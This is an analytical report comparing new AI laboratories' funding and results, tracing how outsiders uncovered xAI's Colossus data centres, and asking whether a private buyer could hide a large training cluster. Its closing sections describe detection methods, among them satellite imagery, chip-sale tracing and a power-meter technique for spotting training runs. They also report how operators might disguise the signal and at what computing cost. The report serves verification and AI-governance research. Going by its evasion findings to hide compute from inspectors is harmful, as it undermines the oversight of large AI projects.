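Meta's recovery casts doubt on the claim that new recruits need years together before they are productive. People from several laboratories, many of whom had never worked together, produced a competitive model in nine months. However, they joined a company that already had data centres, engineers who knew how to run them and AI software developed over a decade. Similarly, star analysts who moved to a more capable firm kept up their performance.

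### Inflection AI

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher. The company raised $225 million that year and another $1.3 billion in June 2023, from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia. It had only about 70 employees. It used the cloud company CoreWeave for compute, and the two planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s.

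Inflection's product was Pi, a chatbot meant to be a kind and supportive companion. In early March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5 and claimed that it came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was then a year old, so by Inflection's own tests the company was about a year behind OpenAI after two years of work. xAI was in about the same position at the time.

Less than two weeks later Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, which hired nearly all their staff and paid Inflection $650 million to license its technology. Inflection used the money to repay investors. The UK's competition regulator classed the deal as a merger but allowed it. Pi had little revenue, and a model that could compete with the next generation would have cost far more than $1.5 billion, so the founders probably saw that they would soon run out of money.

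A team that already worked together had moved to Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world. Seventeen months later, in August 2025, Microsoft released a preview of MAI-1, a model it had trained on about 15,000 H100s, which entered Arena's ranking in 13th place. Suleyman has since explained that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train on its own until the autumn of 2025. Because of that restriction, the result is weak evidence of what the team could have done.

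### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By July she had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before the company had a product. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the lab was later in talks to raise at least another $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more.

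Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July 2026, 17 months after the company's launch. According to *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion for each token, a common design that makes large models cheaper to run. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the main run's cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the corrections. Inkling therefore needed about 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is around a quarter of the rough estimate for Grok-2 and less than a thirtieth of the one for Grok-3. At an MFU of 40%, 10,000 H100s would finish in about 32 days, and renting them at $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $23 million.

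So one successful pretraining run took only a little over 1% of the money Murati had raised. The rest could pay for failed runs, experiments, reinforcement learning and salaries, and experience would save money on these. The estimate treats Inkling's newer Nvidia chips as H100s and leaves out everything after pretraining.

Murati's company also used open models, including its competitor Moonshot's Kimi, to help generate some of its early post-training data, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. It has promised not to do so for its next model. The company admits that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today". Inkling was not on Artificial Analysis's September list of the five best open models, the last of which scored 36.

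Staffing was unsteady here too. Besides Tulloch, the company lost two co-founders, who left for OpenAI in January 2026. It has since hired again and now has about 200 employees. Nvidia supplied the GB300 systems that trained Inkling and agreed in March to provide a gigawatt of its next-generation chips. At the roughly $23 billion per gigawatt that SpaceX has paid, that capacity would cost more than the company has raised, so it will presumably rent the chips or find someone else to finance them.

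A successor, Inkling 2 Small, came 28th in IT之家's November ranking of models for building web pages, with 1,642 points, and Grok 4.7 came 29th with 1,639. The difference is almost certainly noise, and one specialized ranking is a narrow basis for comparing two companies. Still, xAI has spent about 30 times as much as Murati is known to have raised.

### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in 2024 to automate programming. The company later turned to building open models as an American alternative to Chinese ones. In 2025, with about 60 employees, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) mentions talks to raise another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, and computing deals with SpaceX and the cloud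 provider Nebius.

Reflection announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The company claims that Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI had already replaced. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* would place Beam ahead of any other American open model but slightly behind the best Chinese ones. Ten days after Beam's announcement, Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open was the best American open model.

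### Safe Superintelligence and Project Prometheus

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, with the single goal of building an AI that is both safe and far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion that year and about $2 billion in 2025, though The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* puts the total at about $2 billion. Investors valued the company at around $30 billion when it had a few dozen employees.

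SSI relied mainly on Google's AI chips for two years. In July 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the money should give SSI ten times its compute within 12 months and that SSI still has no product. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* reports that Nvidia first had unusual access to SSI's secret research. Nvidia's interest is mild evidence that the research is good, but the deal also won Nvidia a customer from Google.

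Project Prometheus has raised the most. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj, a scientist and biotech investor, started it in November 2025 with $6.2 billion. It raised another $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion, from investors including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation to build AI*). The company aims to build an "artificial general engineer" that can help design physical products such as jet engines and chips.

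The company has recruited more than 120 people, some from Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind. JawaPos' *Bezos Bawa Ambisi AI ke Dunia Fisik* (2026) reports that it has also leased 100,000 square feet in Oakland, California, probably for manufacturing. The company has released nothing, and its sources of compute are unclear.

Bajaj had earlier tried to recruit Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, and her husband Benedikt Jenik, an engineer. The offer letter proposed a 35% stake and a joint salary that would rise to $2 million, according to a Reuters account in The Standard's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*. At the June 2026 valuation, 35% of the company would be worth about $14 billion, although new investors would have diluted the stake. The couple chose to build their own company, which they had already started. Prometheus was only a plan at the time, so their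 refusal is better evidence that some researchers want to be in charge than that money has limits.

### The cases side by side

Ages are as of November 2026, except for Inflection's. The sums for xAI and Meta are capital spending, while those for the start-ups are money raised, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Laboratory | Started | Money | Staff | Compute | Released | Best standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
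| xAI | March 2023 (3 years 8 months) | $59 billion, including X | Over 1,200 in 2025 | Rented, then its own | Grok-1 to Grok 4.7 | Two points behind the leader, August 2026 |
| Meta's new laboratory | June 2025 (17 months) | $72 billion in 2025 alone, for all of Meta | Several thousand before the cuts | Mostly its own | Muse Spark, Muse Wonder and others | Five points behind, September 2026 |
| Inflection AI | 2022 (staff left after 2 years) | $1.5 billion | 70 | CoreWeave | Pi, Inflection-2.5 | About a year behind, by its own tests |
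| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 (21 months) | $2 billion, with more under discussion | About 200 | Nvidia systems | Inkling, Inkling 2 Small | Not among the five best open models |
| Reflection AI | 2024 (over 2 years) | Over $2 billion | About 60 in 2025 | SpaceX, Nebius | Beam | Level with GLM-5.2, by its own tests |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 (2 years 5 months) | About $3 billion, plus a reported $5 billion | About 50 in 2025 | Google, then Nvidia | Nothing | – |
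| Project Prometheus | November 2025 (1 year) | Over $18 billion | Over 120 | Unclear | Nothing | – |

Seven cases are too few to support much of a generalization, and the sample is skewed because all seven became known through a famous founder or a huge sum of money. A start-up that quietly spent $300 million and closed would not be in the table, which probably makes buyers look more successful than they are. But the table also leaves out Anthropic, a well-funded newcomer in 2021, only because it succeeded early enough to count as one of the older laboratories.

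These companies also have different aims. Reflection and Thinking Machines emphasize openness and low cost, and would not necessarily spend more to gain a few points on an index. Safe Superintelligence and Project Prometheus have not released a model, so they provide no evidence either way.

The buyers that released models did so fairly quickly. Inflection, Thinking Machines, Reflection and xAI all had experienced researchers and, apart from xAI, roughly one to a few billion dollars. Only Meta and xAI came within a few points of the leaders on the Intelligence Index, and both spent tens of billions, though Moonshot's record suggests that spending on that scale isn't strictly necessary. Neither Meta nor xAI has held the lead for long.

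Meta's experience fits better with the view that money is enough than with the view that depth takes years, at least for getting near the front. The most useful comparison here is between Meta in April 2025 and Meta a year later, since it holds the company constant. Meta was already rich and had an enormous number of chips when Llama 4 failed, so buying hardware alone had not been enough. It kept adding chips, but the largest change was in who built the models, and Meta used its money to hire those people within a few months.

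The comparison helps much less in judging how far xAI depended on Musk's other companies. Meta and xAI both had existing companies and a great deal of money behind them, so either the companies or the money could explain their results. Chip supply makes the causes harder to separate. Nvidia has invested in xAI, Inflection, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Safe Superintelligence, and in such cases a founder's reputation helps secure both the money and the chips.

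Separating the two explanations would require a buyer with tens of billions of dollars and no technology company behind it. Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus comes closest, but Bezos also founded Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers, and Prometheus isn't trying to build a general-purpose language model.

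## What outsiders saw of the Colossus project, and when

xAI kept Colossus 1 secret from most of Memphis for two to three months after it leased the factory. On 5 June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project. Since then outsiders have pieced together a fairly full picture of it, partly from xAI and partly from people it had no control over.

### Who knew before June 2024

The chamber, Mayor Paul Young and representatives of the utilities knew about the project in advance, according to Michigan Public. The landlord, Phoenix Investors, presumably did too, and Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro must have known at least that xAI was ordering hardware on a huge scale. xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis* adds the county mayor, the governor and US senator Marsha Blackburn to the people the company worked with "throughout the process", but does not give the dates when they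 learned of it.

Officials at the local utility, MLGW, signed nondisclosure agreements before xAI briefed them, as Forbes first reported in July 2024. Smart City Memphis, a local blog, writes that the chamber's leaders also signed one. It isn't clear whether similar agreements bound the mayor, the landlord or the hardware suppliers.

Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the council member whose district includes the factory, learned about the project from the evening news on 5 June. Other council members heard that day or the night before, and the announcement also surprised environmental agencies. xAI hadn't needed their consent. ProPublica explains that the building already had industrial zoning, and that no public body had to review the project because xAI didn't ask for tax incentives. Paying full property tax therefore gave xAI some privacy as well as saving time.

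A few signs were public earlier, but they were hard to interpret. The factory sold for $35 million in December 2023, but the buyer was Phoenix Investors, and the sale revealed nothing about a future tenant. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, by infrastructureresearch, counts from that sale and concludes that xAI had been building for six months by June.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at the site. Epoch AI compiled this record long afterwards, and a road beside an empty factory would have meant little to anyone in April. That date is nine days before the likely start of Musk's 122-day count, which would make the build at least 131 days long.

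The first real disclosure came from a leak. On 25 May, The Information described a presentation in which Musk told investors that he would link 100,000 H100s into one machine by the fall of 2025. Reuters' *Elon Musk plans xAI supercomputer, The Information reports* (2024) repeated the story the same weekend. Musk had already said publicly that the next Grok would need 100,000 chips, so only the plan for a single machine and its date were new. The Decoder noted that the machine's location was unknown.

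People in Memphis had heard rumours of a big announcement for a few weeks, but few expected a supercomputer. On 5 June the chamber's chief executive, Ted Townsend, still wouldn't identify the site, "due to global security concerns", although xAI had leased it by March. The next day a local newspaper asked whether it was the old Electrolux factory. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk’s xAI to host massive supercomputer in Memphis* (2024) reported that the chamber gave no financial details and described the project as awaiting approval from the authorities.

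### What xAI and its partners announced

Musk's own posts are the fastest source. He announced the start of training in July 2024 and the full 100,000 GPUs that September, both as they happened by his account. His numbers for installed chips have held up well. He later gave a breakdown of Colossus 1 that adds up to about 230,000 GPUs, and Anthropic put the number at over 220,000 when it leased the whole site in May 2026.

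xAI has been less accurate about the future. It planned to have a million GPUs in Memphis "by 2026". If that meant the start of the year, it missed by a long way, because its two sites then had about 340,000 between them.

Nvidia's and Supermicro's accounts of the network and racks revealed a lot about the design, but they too depended on xAI wanting publicity.

The chamber handled much of xAI's local publicity and held at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project. In June 2025 it sent residents a postcard naming nine agencies with "regulatory oversight and authority" over the site. Two, MLGW and the state's environment department, told ProPublica they had no such authority. Five others oversaw matters such as fire safety, leaving only the EPA and the county health department clearly responsible for air pollution.

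### Utility papers, land deals and a supplier's accounts

After residents protested, MLGW published fact sheets on the gas and water it would supply. Its chief executive also told the council that the project would need about 150 megawatts, which WREG compared with the utility's usual summer peak of 3,000.

Outsiders could estimate the size of the cluster from that figure. SpaceX later put the power needed for computing at 130 megawatts for the first 100,000 H100s, and cooling and other overheads typically add about 30% at large data centres. At those rates, 150 megawatts would support around 89,000 GPUs if it had to cover overheads, or 115,000 if it didn't.

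The utility's seven contracts with xAI were harder to get. MLGW refused an NPR reporter's records request because she wasn't a citizen of Tennessee.

Outsiders learned more about the wastewater plant because xAI wanted to build it on city land. The company filed preliminary plans with the state in September 2024, estimating the cost at $78 million, and the city council had to vote on selling the site, as Hardiman reported in *Memphis City Council gives final approval to xAI land deal*. But the plans showed only what xAI intended, and it has left the plant unfinished.

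An xAI affiliate bought the warehouse for Colossus 2. Hardiman, in *Colossus*, describes contractors felling rows of pines beside it in late February 2025, when the public still didn't know what the building was for. The chamber announced the project on 7 March, about a week after the clearing began, although xAI had been interested in the site for months.

Another affiliate, MZX Tech, bought the former power plant in Southaven that July. SemiAnalysis described seven working turbines there in September, but its readers were mostly investors and engineers rather than people in Southaven. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* treats neighbours' noise complaints in November as the first public sign that the turbines were running.

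Documents can also reveal a plan before anyone builds it. In May 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center obtained papers showing that xAI was considering 40 to 90 turbines for its second site, according to its *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025). Engineering permits later made the Southaven plant's purpose clear by showing power lines running from it to the warehouse, according to OODA Loop. Property records also exposed a third building, a warehouse near Southaven. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth* reports that Musk said this building would bring xAI's total to nearly two gigawatts.

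Building permits are a poor guide to a data center's total cost because most of the money goes on chips. xAI filed a $659 million permit in March 2026, according to The Daily Memphian's *XAI files $659 million building permit* (2026). That is less than 2% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 had cost by June.

xAI had no control over what its turbine supplier disclosed. Solaris is a listed company that reports to its own shareholders, and from its disclosures SemiAnalysis worked out that xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts of a 1,700-megawatt order book. About 240 megawatts were at Colossus 1, and the joint venture was to own the other 900. Anyone who read these accounts in 2025 could see that xAI was planning a site of about a gigawatt. They couldn't see when the turbines would run, or what xAI was renting from other firms.

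### Counting turbines from the air

The Information reports that after Colossus 1 opened, employees of a rival data-centre company hired a propeller plane and photographed the turbines and what they could see of the cooling. They kept the flight secret, so the public learned what they found only when someone told a reporter.

According to Kerr (2024), the local group Memphis Community Against Pollution had counted at least 18 generators from the ground by November 2024.

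The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, published in April 2025, reports that aerial photographs show 35 turbines. Their combined capacity is 422 megawatts, about as much as the federal utility's gas power plant in nearby Brownsville. Mayor Young replied that xAI had told him only 15 were running. The law center then sent up a thermal camera, and its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 were hot.

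A hot turbine may not be running at full power, but the site's electricity needs also make 15 turbines implausible. At an average of 12 megawatts each, 15 turbines would supply about 180 megawatts, and the 50 that MLGW had approved from the grid would bring the total to 230. Epoch AI estimates the site's computers alone at 278 megawatts by then, excluding cooling. xAI could have managed with 15 turbines only if many of its GPUs were idle.

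Estimates of the number of turbines at Southaven vary more. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the news outlet Floodlight, says the outlet's drone footage showed more than a dozen. The NAACP counted 27 without permits in its April 2026 lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. A month later, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in satellite images, with a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts.

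| Date | Site | Who counted, and how | Turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| By November 2024 | Colossus 1 | Residents, from the ground | At least 18 |
| 9 April 2025 | Colossus 1 | Law center, aerial photographs | 35 |
| April 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI, through the mayor | 15 running |
| 24 April 2025 | Colossus 1 | Law center, thermal camera | 33 running |
| September 2025 | Southaven | SemiAnalysis | 7 running |
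| April 2026 | Southaven | NAACP lawsuit | 27 without permits |
| Mid-May 2026 | Southaven | Cleanview, satellite images | About 59 |

The last two figures probably differ so much because the lawsuit covered only machines operating without a permit, while Cleanview counted everything it could see. xAI was also still adding turbines. By July the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Scientific American.

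### Cooling equipment and the gigawatt claim

In January 2026 Musk presented Colossus 2 as the first AI training cluster to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI replied on 19 January that the site couldn't cool 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. The site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to a Tom's Hardware story that 3DTested reposted. Epoch AI expected it to reach a gigawatt in May.

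Later images support Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the power for the site's computers at 239 megawatts in mid-January, 490 in early April and 946 in mid-June. Adding 30% for overheads gives totals of about 310, 640 and 1,230 megawatts, so the site probably passed a gigawatt between April and June, three to five months after Musk's claim. Epoch AI had once forecast that this would happen in February, which suggests that satellite analysts measure existing capacity more reliably than they predict when more will be added.

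SpaceX's own figures also contradict Musk. Its prospectus lists the first two clusters at Colossus 2 as 210 and 220 megawatts. Even if both had been running in January, the site would have needed only about 560 megawatts, including overheads.

Estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong when a company is replacing that equipment. In September 2025 xAI removed some chillers from Colossus 1 while it was installing cooling towers, and Epoch AI's estimate for the site fell from 340 megawatts to 268, then returned to 340 by November. The GPUs had probably been there throughout, though xAI may have been unable to run all of them.

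Epoch AI's record isn't fully independent either, because it also uses Musk's posts and SpaceX's filings. SemiAnalysis provides a better test of what outsiders could see. In September 2025, many months before the prospectus, it estimated that the cooling at Colossus 2 could support about 200 megawatts, within 5% of the 210 that SpaceX later reported. Its estimate of 110,000 GPUs was correct, but that number was already public.

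### Leaks and the prospectus

Fundraising brought xAI publicity and also led to leaks, because investors want to know what they are paying for. The $6 billion round in May 2024 showed that xAI could afford a large cluster, and the leaked presentation from the same month gave the cluster's size.

The leaked start date was about a year later than the actual one. A week after the chamber's announcement, Hardiman's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* cited an unnamed source who thought an August 2024 start was possible. The Daily Memphian's *XAI supercomputer to turn on mid-August* later gave the date as 15 August and reported that all 100,000 chips had arrived and would go into four halls. That was about three weeks after Musk announced the start of training and two and a half weeks before he declared the full cluster online.

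Leaks have also revealed things that no photograph could. Outsiders learned of xAI's 11% MFU only because someone described an internal memo to reporters.

SpaceX disclosed the most in its 2026 prospectus, when it wanted to sell shares to the public. The prospectus gave the first official accounts of what xAI had spent, up to three years after the spending. It also gave the power of the first 100,000 GPUs, 21 months after they came online. SpaceX risked legal penalties for false statements in the prospectus, a risk Musk's posts seldom carry, but it could still choose what to measure.

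SpaceX says it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days and the second in 64. Epoch AI dates the clearing of the land to 28 February 2025 and the first cluster to about 19 October, 233 days later. If both are right, SpaceX started counting in July, nearly five months after work began.

SpaceX also called xAI the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but its figure of about 1.0 gigawatt covers Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. They are separate sites, and xAI had just leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The two clusters at Colossus 2 account for 430 megawatts and Colossus 1 for about 340 by Epoch AI's estimate. The remaining 230 or so may be part of the next expansion, which appears from satellite images to have been complete two weeks after SpaceX filed this version.

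Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two sites at the end of 2025 total $22 billion, about 17% more than the $18.8 billion of capital spending that SpaceX reported for its AI business through that date. Leased chips may explain part of the difference.

### How long the project stayed private

| What outsiders learned | True from | Public from | Channel | xAI's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI had a site in Memphis | By March 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Chamber's announcement | Yes |
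| Gas turbines powered it | June 2024 | By 1 August 2024 | Residents' reports | No |
| 100,000 GPUs were online | 2 September 2024 | The same day | Musk's post | Yes |
| 35 turbines stood outside | By April 2025 | 9 April 2025 | Aerial photographs | No |
| xAI was preparing a second site | By 28 February 2025 | 7 March 2025 | Chamber's announcement | Yes |
| Colossus 2 was short of a gigawatt | January 2026 | 19 January 2026 | Satellite images | No |
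| What xAI had spent | 2023–2025 | By 1 June 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus | Only by selling shares |

If xAI signed its lease in March 2024, it kept the location quiet for 66 to 96 days. The secrecy covered about half of the five or six months from the lease to the full 100,000 GPUs, but only the first 33 of the 122 days Musk gives for the build. Outsiders learned which city the cluster was in about four weeks before the first racks arrived and 89 days before it was complete. They had about seven months' notice of Colossus 2 before its first GPUs came online.

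The notice did little to help opponents of the turbines. The law center asked the health department for xAI's permits on 1 August 2024, learned there were none, and on 26 August wrote to demand an investigation, a week before Musk declared the cluster online. The department held its public hearing on xAI's permit application the following April, nearly eight months later.

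## Whether a private buyer could keep such a project hidden

Outsiders learned about Colossus partly because xAI wanted attention. A buyer who wanted secrecy would announce nothing, so outsiders would have to infer the project from its building, electricity use, purchases and staff. Some suppliers would always know about it. The chip maker would need an address to deliver 100,000 GPUs, and the utility would notice a customer that wanted as much power as 100,000 homes. It is harder to say whether anyone who doesn't do business with the buyer would find out, and how soon.

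Most research on hidden AI projects is about governments checking whether other governments are keeping an agreement on AI. A private buyer has fewer ways to hide a project than a state does, but may have no duty to tell anyone about it.

### How far size narrows the search

By SpaceX's figure for Colossus 1, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts for computing, or roughly 170 with cooling and other overheads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. That range is a 70% confidence interval, and Pilz and Heim thought they had probably missed some data centres. Even so, anyone looking for a cluster of this size would have about a thousand sites to check, and could rule out most of them because 130 megawatts is 13 times the cut-off.

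Size doesn't show what a building is for. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, and the largest reach 500. Smelters and paper mills also draw large, steady loads. Local planning documents may not help, since Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data* warns residents that they can describe a data centre as just "light industrial".

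Satellite images can narrow the search further because a building full of GPUs needs unusual cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. They cite a test in which a program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and nobody had tried to disguise the buildings.

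The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are useful for tracking construction at known sites but poor for finding new ones. Commercial images start at around $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering Tennessee would cost at least $1.6 million, and anyone watching for construction would need to buy it repeatedly. Images of a data centre site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024 show two fenced yards and some storage units. The owner didn't announce the project until October, and an analyst could not have told from the earlier images that a data centre was planned.

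Estimates of capacity are rough too. FAS reports that counting the cooling equipment at Colossus 1 gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. The same proportional margin on a 170-megawatt site would correspond to between 67,000 and 167,000 H100s.

Epoch AI now lists 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts for computing, an average of about 157 megawatts. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would be slightly smaller than the average site on the list. But because Epoch AI relies on permits and company statements as well as images, its list shows how much outsiders can learn about projects that leave public records, but not how many projects have left none.

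### Ways of checking, and who has to cooperate

Several surveys list methods for checking on AI projects, and their lists overlap a good deal. For a private buyer, the most important difference among the methods is whose help each one requires.

| Method | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and power equipment | Nobody's | Weak below about 10 megawatts |
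| Power records | A large, steady load | The utility's | Factories and crypto mines look similar |
| Chip sales records | Who bought how many chips | Chip makers' and resellers' | Chips already sold are harder to trace |
| Informants and interviews | What a site is for | Employees' | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Inspections | What the chips are doing | The owner's, unless a law or treaty compels him | Someone has to find the site first |

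Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They describe six "layers" of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for several months: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. The three that depend on people need little preparation, while the technical ones will probably remain easy to get around until engineers do much more work on them.

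Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements. Outsiders relied largely on these to follow Colossus, which suggests that a determined buyer could hide a project considerably better than xAI did.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include financial intelligence and only two would monitor where researchers work. That emphasis makes sense between states, but a private buyer has to find money and staff, so the two less common methods may matter more for him than the proposals suggest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, along with secure channels for whistleblowers, because AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical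 trace.

### Recognizing training from a power meter

Once someone has found a building that draws 130 megawatts, its electricity use may reveal what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, preprint, October 2026) proposes a method that needs only a meter on the building's power supply.

The method is to look for the swings in power use during training. About once a second, power use drops by roughly 30% while the GPUs pause to exchange results. Answering users' questions also takes a lot of electricity, but requests start and finish at different times, so the load doesn't rise and fall regularly.

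A search for one fixed beat works badly because real runs speed up and slow down as parts overheat or networks clog. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting signal. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly each possible beat stands out in each piece. It then finds the path through the pieces with the highest score:

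score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) / 36

A slowly drifting beat keeps a high score. Random fluctuations may be strong in a single piece, but connecting them takes large jumps, which lower the score.

In simulated recordings, the program recognized at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the recordings in which the data centre was mainly answering users. A search for a fixed beat caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose beat drifted moderately. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, because with one reading a second the program caught only a third of the runs.

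A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% error rate would cause about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings. For each one they calculate p, which is roughly the share of 5,000 innocent recordings that score at least as high, and turn it into a weight:

weight = 1 / (2√p)

The program multiplies the weights and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording that outscores all 5,000 innocent ones has a weight of about 35, so two of these are enough to trigger the alarm. A recording with a middling score has a weight of about 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method gave three false alarms. If inspectors used it at 1,325 sites, they could expect one or two false alarms.

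Operators who know about the meter can try to disturb the beat. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to do this at different strengths, and the program still caught at least 95% of the recordings in 43 of the 46 settings. Only extremely uneven training steps hid a large share of the recordings. Such steps waste computation because a very large step teaches the model little more than a medium-sized one.

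A small language model trained with the first version of this scheme needed 267% more computing than normal training to reach the same result, and the program still caught all 200 simulated runs within six hours. The second version needed 93% more, and 13% of its runs escaped detection for a whole day. The second version is therefore the better guide to how much extra computing hiding requires, since the first didn't work. Adjusting the training settings reduced the second version's extra computing to 81%.

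If a frontier model had the same 93% penalty, a run that normally takes 30 days on 100,000 GPUs would take 58. A rich buyer could pay for the extra electricity, but he would lose about a month, and he was spending so much in order to save time.

The penalty could be quite different at full scale. The test model had 30 million parameters, while Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling has 975 billion. The detection results come from simulated power data because operators don't publish measurements from whole facilities, and Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the power pattern for answering users. The method would also flag other machines with a regular cycle, and might flag some ordinary AI work done in large batches.

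Another problem is that batteries like the Megapacks at Colossus, if they were big enough, would flatten the signal as they smoothed the load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves. But that requires even more access to the site, and their method already assumes the inspector owns the meter and the operator can't tamper with it.

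### What the buyer's purchases and staff reveal

At about $42,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $4.2 billion. Few companies can fill an order that large, and it would stand out to any of them. The public might not hear of it, though. US accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that brings in at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to name that customer. The order would have been about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, which is below that threshold.

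Small suppliers give away more, because one buyer can fill most of their order book, as xAI did at the turbine company Solaris.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. But this estimate covers only what the public can trace. A government that could demand Nvidia's sales records could presumably account for many more of them.

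Buyers differ most in what they must publish about their finances. The table shows what is usually required in the United States.

| Trace | Billionaire using his own money | Private firm with outside investors | Listed firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | No duty to publish | Investors see them | Public, usually without a figure for each project |
| Raising money | Nothing if he has the cash; share sales show the sum but not its purpose | A short public notice, and presentations that can leak | Documents for each public sale of shares or bonds |
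| Chip orders | Known to the supplier | Known to the supplier and perhaps to investors | Known to the supplier, and part of published capital spending |

The billionaire has the most privacy if he has cash. If his money is in shares, he may have to sell some, and a director or large shareholder of a listed company has to report sales within two business days. If he borrows against the shares instead, the company's annual statement to shareholders normally shows how many he has pledged. Outsiders could learn from either disclosure that he has raised billions, but not what he plans to spend the money on.

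Securities law makes a listed firm disclose much more than a private one, but may not do so before the project is finished. A large US company has 40 days after a quarter ends to file its quarterly accounts. A purchase on the first day of a quarter might therefore stay out of the published accounts for about 130 days, slightly longer than the 122 days Musk says it took to build Colossus 1. An order of $4.2 billion would have been 6% of Meta's capital spending in 2025 and could easily have gone unnoticed among its other data centres, but the same order from a medium-sized listed company would stand out.

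xAI was in the middle column in 2024, when its presentation to investors leaked. Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus also has outside investors, but the public still doesn't know where it gets its computing power.

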